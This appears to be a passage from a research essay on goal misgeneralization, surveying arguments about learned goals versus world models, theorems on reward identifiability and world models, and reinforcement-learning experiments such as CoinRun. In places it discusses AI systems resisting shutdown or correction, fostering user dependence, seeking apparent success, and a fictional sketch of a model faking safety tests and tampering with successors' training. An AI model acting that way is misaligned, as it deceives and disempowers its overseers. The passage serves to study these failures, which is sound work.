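A commenter on Soares's essay questions whether AI systems would learn all the lessons in his valley together. Solving scientific problems and pursuing goals coherently may have the same deep structure but still develop at very different times. The commenter notes that matter and energy are equivalent, but it would have been badly wrong to predict before the industrial revolution that superhuman amounts of energy would soon bring superhuman amounts of matter. If scientific ability develops well before coherent goals, developers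 could have very capable systems while the free parameter still has little effect on what those systems do.

### The description-length argument

People sometimes shorten the argument to the claim that training is unlikely to find the right goal because endlessly many goals fit the training data. That would follow only if training picked among them at random. As a reader of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* points out, current methods, which begin by imitating human writing, certainly don't sample evenly from all possible minds.

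A better version of the argument starts from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions when several fit the data. One measure of simplicity is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky claims that a relatively simple structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, and that alignment has no such simple core. A related argument, about knowledge instead of thinking, is that the world follows compact laws but no such laws describe what people value.

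A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a learner gives each candidate goal a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. After training, the odds of the intended goal against a proxy goal are

2^(nb − D)

Here D is how many bits longer the intended goal is, n is the number of training cases on which the two goals disagree, and b is the average evidence, in bits, that each of those cases gives for the intended goal.

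If D = 300 and the learner correctly assumes that raters are right 90% of the time, b is about 2.5, and it takes about 120 cases that separate the goals to bring the odds to even. If only one training case in a thousand separates them, that means about 120,000 training cases. But if the learner keeps the same assumption and raters side with the proxy in 60% of the separating cases, b is about −0.6, and more data makes the proxy more likely. If no case separates the goals, n is zero, and the proxy keeps its full advantage however long training lasts.

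The value of D is open to challenge, because an agent might not need a complete description of human values as its goal. Its world model may already contain one, and the goal could refer to it in far fewer bits. If the reference takes 20 extra bits instead of 300, eight separating cases are enough. It is disputed whether pretrained models contain a suitable description. A reference to "what the raters approve of" may also be just as short as a reference to "what people want". A short reference makes the intended goal easier to learn, but feedback still has to distinguish it from similar goals.

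The other half of the comparison is also doubtful. The shortest program for perfect chess examines every possible continuation, which no computer could finish doing. A system that plays well in practice needs many learned shortcuts. A program for general ability that a real machine can run may also be long, and it might not divide neatly into a planner and a goal. If it doesn't, Soares's free parameter would be hard to find in it.

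*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* declines to judge this point of Yudkowsky's. A commenter suggests he means roughly that general intelligence would fit into a fairly simple textbook and alignment would not. Nobody has written either textbook, so the difference in length is a guess. The assumption that training ranks solutions by anything like program length is also a guess.

### Mistakes an agent can find for itself

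After training, an agent can also correct its beliefs by acting in the world. Suppose that the answers to logarithm problems in its training data began with the digit 2 far too often. The agent learned to calculate logarithms, since it had to get the other digits right, but it also acquired a strong habit of starting its answers with 2. Later it designs a suspension bridge, and the simulated bridge behaves absurdly in a storm. The agent traces the fault to a logarithm and recalculates it, ignoring the habit, without a trainer's help. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to find such errors, because plans that depend on false beliefs go wrong.

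That repair was possible because the error caused a failure in time to fix it, and the model could still think clearly enough to trace the failure to its cause. Many false beliefs never meet these conditions. An agent that wrongly believes a road is closed doesn't take it, so it doesn't find out. A mistake about once-a-century storms may go unnoticed for as long as the bridge stands. Some mistakes wreck the project or the agent the first time they matter. The agent also has to keep what it learned. Byrnes judged that the public models of early 2025 could not permanently revise their knowledge, and such a model would have to rediscover the logarithm habit in every task.

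An agent's goal affects which errors it looks for. An agent that wants its bridge to stand will run the storm test, but one that only wants the bridge to look finished has little reason to run a test nobody asked to see. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* describe such a tendency in current models, which they call "apparent-success-seeking". If they are right, a flawed goal can keep false beliefs in place, and experience may not correct an agent's world model while its goal stays wrong.

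### Desires judged by desires

Suppose trainers want a model to value kindness, but raters score flattery slightly higher. The model learns the goals of doing things that seem kind and, where it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. Later it observes its own behavior and detects the goal of creating dependence. Nothing has failed in the way the bridge did, because people who depend on the model come back to it, as it predicted.

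An AI that examines its own desires might dislike its taste for dependence and try to drop it. It might also decide that it dislikes being kind, or blend the flattery and the kindness into a new trait that leads somewhere else. Its existing desires determine which of these happens, because events in the world can't test desires the way they test beliefs. This is what Yudkowsky means when he says that reflection could settle on many different goals.

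A model's existing desires still give it some standard for judging a new one. If it also cares about honesty and people's independence, the taste for dependence conflicts with much of what it wants, and reflection could well remove it. A model with largely good desires might correct their remaining faults, much as largely sound thinking cleared up the problem with the logarithm. The parallel doesn't hold when the faults are large. An agent with mostly false beliefs will keep running into failures, which at least give it a chance to learn, but one with mostly bad desires may reflect on them, remove the few good ones and be satisfied with the result.

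Whether experience can correct an agent's flaw depends largely on whether the flaw is in its beliefs or its goals. Suppose Alice has two assistants. One wants to book restaurants, and the other wants to do whatever Alice prefers and believes that she prefers restaurants. They behave alike until the pandemic, when Alice asks for a video call instead. The second assistant learns that its belief was wrong and changes its plan, while the first still wants to book a restaurant and learns only that Alice is an obstacle. An agent that wants to do what people prefer treats a mistake about their preferences as a mistake about the world, which experience can correct. However, what Alice says and does may still be too little to reveal what she prefers, and there are formal limits on inferring preferences from such evidence.

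Trainers would first have to instill that wish to serve Alice's preferences, and make it strong enough to override the agent's other goals. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about training an agent to accept correction, because an agent that plans well treats attempts to redirect it as an obstacle. In his list for MIRI, he compares such training to taking a system that has mastered arithmetic and teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. He reports that MIRI researchers looked for a formula describing an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't seek it, and never found a coherent one. Soares imagines a company that trains its system not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to allow shutdown. He predicts that as the system's abilities generalize, it will keep the lesson about beliefs but lose the one about shutdown.

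His prediction is more persuasive for shutdown than for Alice's preferences. An agent that wants what Alice prefers has its own reason to listen to her, since she is its best source on her preferences. It would stop listening if it became confident that it knew them better than she did, which would be dangerous if it was wrong.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that the AI agents of spring 2026 didn't try to stop users from changing their instructions mid-task, and followed the new ones. This is less resistance than one might expect from Yudkowsky's argument. Some reviewers of the essay suspected that such agents only pursue reward. One commenter thought the agents weren't yet coherent enough for the question to arise, and said that Claude gets annoyed at interruptions. Ordinary work is a weak test of resistance, because an agent loses little by switching from one office task to another.

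Designers might also give an agent a lasting signal about its conduct by tying its rewards to its beliefs. Human compassion seems to work somewhat like this. People feel for a friend they believe is suffering, even when the friend is far away, and this response generally doesn't fade with age. If researchers could find the relevant beliefs inside a network, they could attach a reward to them, and the agent's growing knowledge would serve the goal. However, an error in reading those beliefs would become an error in the reward, which the agent might learn to exploit.

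### Pressure after deployment

When a model behaves badly, users complain, customers leave, and developers retrain it. The claim that nothing corrects a wrong goal assumes that these efforts have stopped. According to *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the leading AI companies rely on this kind of correction and plan to make only small changes from one model to the next, apply their best current methods at every step, and use each new model to help improve those methods. One commenter's anecdotal account is consistent with trial-and-error correction that overshoots: Claude 4.6 was rather sycophantic, and Claude 4.7 was less so but colder and more argumentative.

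Commercial pressure acts on what customers notice and care about, though. A model that makes customers dependent on it may lose very few of them. Companies may also find that added ability earns more than added alignment, at least while systems are weak. And retraining works only as long as a model can't prevent it. Another commenter on the same essay sketches a series of models that each seem harmless and pass every safety test, until one fakes its tests and secretly tampers with the training of its successors. This could happen even if ability rises gradually, because a small step can be enough to make deception succeed. The sketch is fiction, but the companies' plan does depend on their noticing a bad goal while they can still change it.

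A goal that nobody corrects might still be good enough. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares AI systems to image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Adversarial examples, pictures altered to fool classifiers, can make them fail in ways no person would, yet classifiers may be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. AI systems with strange motives might behave safely enough in the same way. But a classifier in ordinary use is mostly given unaltered pictures. A planner searches for whatever its goal ranks highest, as one did when it found actions that let a simulated humanoid float in midair, so it is much more likely to come upon the cases where the goal is wrong.

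## What proofs and probes show about learned world models and rewards

The argument that experience corrects beliefs but not goals is informal, and most of its examples are invented. Researchers have proved theorems and run experiments on two narrower, related questions: what an agent must know about its world to do well in many situations, and how much its behavior reveals about its goals.

### What a competent agent must know

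Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent can cope with a wide range of changed conditions only if it has learned what causes what in its environment. Their agent observes some features of the environment and makes one decision, and a utility function scores the result. The environment follows a *causal model*, a graph showing which variables influence which others, together with the probabilities that go with those influences. A shift in conditions alters variables, for example by fixing one at a single value or adding a constant to it, and the agent knows which shift has happened. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

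The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment there by making random decisions. To decide well from the start, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Suppose an agent chooses optimally under every such shift and every random mixture of shifts. According to the theorem, anyone who knows the utility function can then use the agent's choices to work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that affect the utility. If the agent has regret of at most a small δ, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

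The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. It also assumes that the decision doesn't change the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to decisions that do. An observer can recover the model by mixing shifts in varying proportions and noting the proportion at which the agent changes its decision. At that point the old and new decisions are equally good, which gives an equation for the environment's probabilities.

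Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that act over many steps. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals ("reach this state, then that one") or a choice between two sequences. For every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of an ideal agent, so here δ is a failure rate. Its choices then determine the probability P of each transition with an error of at most

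√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 when n is 51 and 0.0105 when n is 5,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the ideal one on goals with 5,001 sub-goals must know this probability to within about 0.03. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.021, about twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

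In the proof, an observer recovers the agent's world model by offering it choices between two goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The observer asks the agent to pull the lever 100 times and lets it aim for either at most r openings or more than r. When r is 40, a capable agent aims for more than 40, and when r is 90, it aims for at most 90. An ideal agent switches at r = 70, which shows that it acts on a probability of about 0.7. A less capable agent may switch a little too early or too late, so its choices reveal the probability less precisely.

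Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed one that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be recovered from its choices. They also tested their method for recovering world models on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. The original proof covered only agents that see the whole environment and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions and showed that less capable agents must contain a world model too.

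### What the theorems leave open

All these proofs show that a competent agent has a world model, not that training produces broad competence. Richens and Everitt point out that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but the agent can't learn one that its data don't determine. For instance, records in which a disease and a symptom occur together don't generally show which causes the other, and a doctor needs to know that to predict whether suppressing the symptom will cure the disease.

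The theorems therefore describe any agent that stays competent under a shift, whether its goal is right or wrong. An agent that skillfully heads for red objects in new mazes must have learned whatever matters for reaching those objects. If its world model had failed, it would be in the "ability lost" row of the earlier table. The theorems don't show how often training produces agents in the other row.

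The theorems also do not compare world models with goals. The agents in the 2025 theorem receive their goals from outside. The 2024 theorem measures regret against one fixed utility function, so it assumes that the agent keeps pursuing that utility under every shift. An agent that switched to a proxy goal would violate this assumption.

The 2025 theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge. An agent that knows how likely each combination of outcomes is can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which outcome causes the other. If something interferes with one of the outcomes, the agent needs to know which causes which.

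### Good predictions without the underlying law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions of their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other motions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests whether a neural network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's law.

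Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets circling a star and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the planets' next positions. It did this very well in solar systems it had not seen. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth that of a baseline that repeats the last known position.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. A network that already used Newton's law should need only a few examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger experiment, they searched for the formula that best described its force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The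 five formulas were all different and all wrong, and three didn't include distance. They also gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. The same search, run on that method's predictions, found Newton's law every time.

In the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces separately for each planet, so the planet's mass made no difference. The comparison therefore did not penalize the network for not knowing the masses, which barely affect the orbits, when it was given only positions. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and again failed to recover Newton's law.

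Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves predicted a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When learning a new task, a network that kept track of the board should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same board and differently if they don't. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but in a way that left the same moves legal, so it had learned enough about the board for its original task of predicting legal moves.

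The world model transferred in part to other tasks, even though it did not cover the whole board. Every type of network in the study did better on all three new tasks after training on Othello moves. The trained transformer learned to identify which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure with orbits to how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Using a simplified version of their simulation, it first replaced the grid of separate position labels with continuous coordinates. According to the paper, separate labels can leave nearby points in space far apart in the network's internal representation. The network then learned a consistent model, Kepler's, and fitted ellipses to the orbits. When the network could see only the last two positions, it learned Newton's model instead. Two positions are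 enough to give a planet's location and velocity, which is all Newton's law needs to predict the next step, but too few to fit an ellipse.

The reply shows that a transformer can learn Newton's law from orbits, but the researchers already knew the law when they looked for the right setting. When the network could draw on a long history, it learned Kepler's ellipses instead, which fit the training data just as well. Newton's model would still work for a planet moving among several stars, but Kepler's would fail because such a planet doesn't follow an ellipse.

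A world model that has learned only that orbits are ellipses fits the same training data as one that has learned Newton's law of gravitation. Learned goals have roughly the same problem, since "book restaurants" and "book what Alice prefers" also fit the same data. To support the claim that world models generalize further than goals, one would need to show that training leaves this ambiguity less often in world models than in goals.

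These networks were small and trained only to make predictions on narrow data, so the results may not apply to today's large models. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the 10 values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining moments were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the models had to recognize an unlabeled quantity, which is harder than applying a law they know by name.

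### Why the same behavior fits many rewards

Inferring a reward function from behavior is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early paper on the problem, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given behavior is optimal. This set is always too large to identify a single reward function. For example, it includes a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviors are equally good.

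An invented example with two states shows why this matters. A lamp is either dark or lit, and at each step a robot can press a button or wait. In training, pressing switches the lamp from dark to lit or back, and waiting leaves it as it is. The robot presses when the lamp is dark and waits when it is lit. At least three reward functions explain this:

- *Light* gives 1 point for each step that ends with the lamp lit.
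- *Routine* gives 1 point for pressing when the lamp is dark and for waiting when it is lit.
- *Thrift* gives the same points as Light but takes away 2 for each press.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a lamp that stays lit is worth 10 points in total, which easily justifies losing 2 points for a single press under Thrift.

Now an electrician rewires the lamp so that it changes at every step unless the robot presses the button. The robot knows exactly how the new wiring works.

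| Reward | When the lamp is dark | When the lamp is lit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Waits | Presses | The lamp stays lit |
| Routine | Presses | Waits | The lamp stays dark |
| Thrift | Waits | Waits | The lamp is lit every other step |

Under Routine, the robot keeps the lamp dark and gets full points by its own scoring. Its world model is perfect and its planning is sound, so if the designers wanted light, this is goal misgeneralization. Under Thrift, the robot lets the lamp flicker because keeping it lit would now earn 1 point a step but lose 2.

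Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly how much freedom remains. A reward function R explains a set of optimal actions if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state s such that

E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action a, with the two sides equal only for the optimal actions. Here s′ is the next state. For Thrift in training, Ψ is 8 for the dark lamp and 10 for the lit one. Pressing in the dark gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which matches, while waiting gives 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which falls short. Anyone can use the condition to invent further reward functions: pick any number for each state, decide how far each wrong action should fall short, and solve for R.

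Other kinds of data narrow down the reward further. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare pairs of short stretches of behavior and make more mistakes the closer the two are in value. With unlimited comparisons, how often people make mistakes shows how much better one stretch is than another, and the data determine the reward for every step that can occur. Such data would distinguish Thrift from Light but not Routine from Light, because Routine and Light give the same points for every step possible under the old wiring. They differ only on steps that the old wiring rules out, such as pressing in the dark and staying in the dark.

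As long as the environment stays the same, the remaining ambiguity about the reward function is usually harmless, because the reward functions that fit the data mostly lead to the same best behavior. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can change completely in a new environment. Data about behavior can at best determine the average reward for each action in each state. If only these averages are known, then for any action whose consequences have changed, and any average reward, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that average reward in the new environment.

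The proof requires solving two equations. Suppose the button in the original wiring works 90% of the time in training and 80% of the time once it is worn. Under Light, pressing it in the dark earns 0.9 points on average in training. A reward of 11.8 for a press that works and −97.2 for one that fails has the same average in training, but with the worn button the average drops to −10, so the robot does better to leave the lamp dark.

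A learning method is unlikely to arrive at a penalty of −97.2, and smaller changes in the environment require even more extreme numbers. The theorem shows that the data can't rule out failure, not that failure is likely. It also requires rewards that depend on the next state. Routine is more worrying because it is about as simple as Light.

### Reward models that fit the data and still mislead

Measuring the reward directly doesn't fully solve the problem. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes networks trained to reproduce the true reward from examples of an expert's play. In one small grid world, a network's output closely matched the true reward on the training examples but differed significantly in another environment. Agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well in both environments as those trained on the true one, a result the paper attributes partly to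 luck. The same network would have rewarded an agent for walking to an object that destroys the goal.

A reward model can have a low average error and still badly overrate a particular state. Suppose its only error is overrating one state by one point, and that state makes up 10 of 10,000 training examples. Its average error is 0.001, but a planner may go to that state and stay there. This is why the simulation lemma uses the largest error in any state, which the average error on the training data doesn't limit.

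McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a related problem with rewards learned from preferences. Researchers usually test such a reward function on the agent that learned alongside it. When McKinney and colleagues used finished reward functions to train new agents from scratch, some of the new agents failed. How badly they failed could depend on the design of the reward model and the mix of behavior in its data. One plausible reason for the failures is that a new agent tries things the original agent had stopped doing by the time the reward model was finished.

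Later results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested a method that uses feedback to correct a faulty reward function. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, new agents trained on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal. But in glucose monitoring, performance fell when the new agents trained for much longer than those used during the repair. A reward function that works for a moderate amount of training may therefore fail when agents train for longer.

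### Many tasks against one environment

Competence across many tasks requires an accurate world model, while behavior in a single environment doesn't fully determine the reward. These results don't by themselves show that world models generalize further than learned goals, because they rest on different amounts of evidence. The world-model result uses an agent's choices under many goals or shifts, while the reward result uses only its behavior in one environment.

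Equally little evidence leaves the world model as undetermined as the reward. A robot that presses the button whenever the lamp is dark may know what the button does, or it may not know and just follow the Routine reward, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. Richens and colleagues draw the same parallel, noting that fully determining the environment requires an agent's behavior under several goals, while fully determining its reward requires its behavior in several environments.

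More varied evidence also narrows down the reward. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that demonstrations can identify the reward if they come from two sufficiently different environments, or from agents that discount the future at two different rates. Their proof covers agents with a built-in preference for somewhat random actions, which makes their choices more informative. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, because most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar gaps in what can be inferred about the reward. In the lamp example, one demonstration by someone who wants light and knows about the new wiring would rule out both Routine and Thrift.

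Mathematically, then, the asymmetry claim depends on what kind of variation training provides. Developers can vary the levels an agent trains in, but demonstrations with a hundred more lamps wired like the original would not distinguish Light from Routine.

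## Reinforcement-learning agents that stay competent and pursue the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, which first circulated in 2021. The training levels varied widely, but never in the one detail that separated the intended goal from a proxy. The researchers adapted games from Procgen, which uses a program to generate new levels so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. Each agent was a neural network that saw the screen and learned by trial and error, normally on 100,000 levels over 200 million time steps.

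### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and competently navigated to the end of the level.

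They also trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and varied how far the coin could be from the wall. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to fetch it wherever it was.

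An agent that runs to the end sometimes touches the coin by accident, so both groups estimated how often this would happen with an invisible coin. In the original experiment, agents that had only seen the coin at the wall missed it less often than this estimate predicted, so the coin may have attracted them a little. In the repeat, the agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

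In the second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. Larger regions helped, but agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore learn the wrong goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the right one.

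In a variant of the maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about shape or color, which the training did not specify.

In the third game, the agent collects keys to open chests and earns reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly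 because it came across keys more often than rewards.

### Two parts with different proxies

Each agent in these experiments has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Langosco and colleagues examined the CoinRun critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

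They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that maximized that estimate would have stopped there. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to rate the wall highly and the actor to move right, but neither had learned to value the coin.

The critic falsely predicts a reward at a wall where there is no coin. If training had continued on the new levels, the missing reward would have shown that this prediction was wrong. But the actor doesn't use the critic when it plays, and the agents did no more learning during the tests, so nothing corrected either part.

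### Could the agent have done the right thing?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only by how the agent behaves in the new setting. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal there. If it isn't, they classify the result as a capability failure.

The condition matters for CoinRun because Langosco and colleagues themselves suggest that an agent might not recognize the coin away from its usual place. Shah and colleagues' standard would require showing that a little tuning gets the trained agent to fetch the coin. The result with 2% of levels doesn't quite show this, because those agents saw displaced coins throughout training.

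The agent that follows a misleading partner around colored spheres raises the same doubt. Shah and colleagues found this failure in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose, so it is better evidence than the examples they designed themselves. In training, the partner often vanished partway through, and the agent learned to remember the order of the spheres it had seen. Shah and colleagues list two skills for the agent, crossing the terrain and imitating others. Neither includes working out the order alone, so the case meets their condition only if light tuning would bring out that ability.

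Their example with a language model is a clearer case of a competent system pursuing the wrong goal. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each expression contained two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before it answered. With one or three unknowns, Gopher generalized correctly. With none, it asked a pointless question first. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, then answered 8. It could do the sum, and the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Its behavior fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

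A learned goal can also be partly wrong. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world where monsters chase it and shields protect it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though it favored shields less strongly than an agent that pursued only shields would. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

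In another of Shah and colleagues' worlds, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learns continuously, and the world is never reset. As it got better at chopping, it felled nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. The agent's own growing skill had caused the distribution shift. It later learned to leave enough trees standing, because low reward kept penalizing the mistake and the trees could recover. When they made it impossible for trees to grow back from nothing, the agent still cut them all down and had no chance to correct the mistake.

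### Why a good average can hide a wrong goal

If a few varied levels can correct a proxy goal, it matters how many are needed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sorts levels by whether they can expose a proxy. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score on the true goal. In the cheese maze, levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and most of the others are distinguishing. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share after deployment. The risk of goal misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

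Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average score over the training levels, but in practice it finds a policy that is only within some ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if scores lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within ε of the best average pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and scores more than βC below the best possible on the true goal.

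Suppose there are 1,000 training levels and the cheese is outside the corner in 10 of them. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets a score of 1 on 990 levels and 0 on the other 10, so it averages 0.99. If training can end with any policy whose average is within 0.02 of the best, it can end with this mouse. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of levels after deployment, the same mouse averages 0.1. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but how likely it is depends on which policies the learning method tends to find.

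Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a remedy based on regret, which is how far the agent's score on a level falls short of the best possible score. During training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. For the mouse that runs to the corner, the adversary picks only levels where the cheese is somewhere else, because the mouse's regret on those levels is 1.

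A policy that can see the layout of each level could in principle play all of them perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of this minimum loses at most 0.02 on average under any mix of levels, including the mix after deployment, however rare the informative levels were at first. Training against an adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret would not give this guarantee, because the adversary could choose levels in which no policy does well, and these reveal nothing about the agent's goal.

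The guarantee assumes that the training program can produce levels that distinguish the goals and that the reward in those levels is correct. Both assumptions are plausible for a cheese maze. For Alice's assistant, they would have required someone to simulate a pandemic before one happened and to know how the assistant should behave in it.

### How the remedy worked in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. One was a version of the cheese maze, and another was a version of keys and chests. In the third, the cheese was on a dish in most training levels and away from it in the tests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

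With ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, agents in the corner maze and in keys and chests pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish world, the threshold was about 1%, and in CoinRun, 2% had been enough. The share of distinguishing levels an agent needs therefore differs a lot between environments, so designers can't safely assume that a small percentage will be enough.

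The adversarial methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them again. The simpler method replays stored levels unchanged, while a more advanced one also edits them to create similar levels. In the corner maze, agents trained with any of the variants learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some variants needed fewer. The editing method worked in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, as long as it was given the true best score for each level.

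That knowledge came from an algorithm that solved each level exactly, which isn't available for most real tasks. Without it, the researchers estimated the best score from the highest the agent had achieved in the level. In keys and chests, this made the editing method do worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high score there by chance. The estimate of the best score is then too low, the regret looks small, and the adversary skips the levels that would have exposed the wrong goal.

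The methods also had trouble when distinguishing levels were very rare. The simpler method can't replay a level it has never sampled, and the edits in the main experiments couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the edits could do this, the advanced method sometimes prevented the failure even when the original training levels contained no distinguishing ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better adversaries, able to find or invent the rare levels that expose a proxy goal. If so, greater capability could help keep agents pursuing the intended goal, at least where the reward in those levels is correct. Their most advanced methods tended to be the most robust, but the experiments used grid worlds, and in keys and chests, wrong estimates misled the more flexible adversary more badly.

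### Shifts that leave the skill alone

A fair test of the asymmetry claim needs a shift that could have damaged either the agent's skills or its goal. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, they left the enemies, obstacles and controls unchanged from training. The agent kept its skills and lost the intended goal, but running to the wall was exactly what it had practiced, so the shift did little to test its skill.

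Both groups also chose cases in which the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and Shah and colleagues included only examples in which the system visibly kept its abilities. Examples selected this way can't show that goals fail more often than skills do. Skills can fail too, as the sphere agent's did as soon as its view was flipped.

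A version of CoinRun that produces the opposite failure would probably be easy to build. The coin would be in a different place in every training level, but no level would contain a pit. In a test with pits, the agent would presumably head for the coin and fall in.

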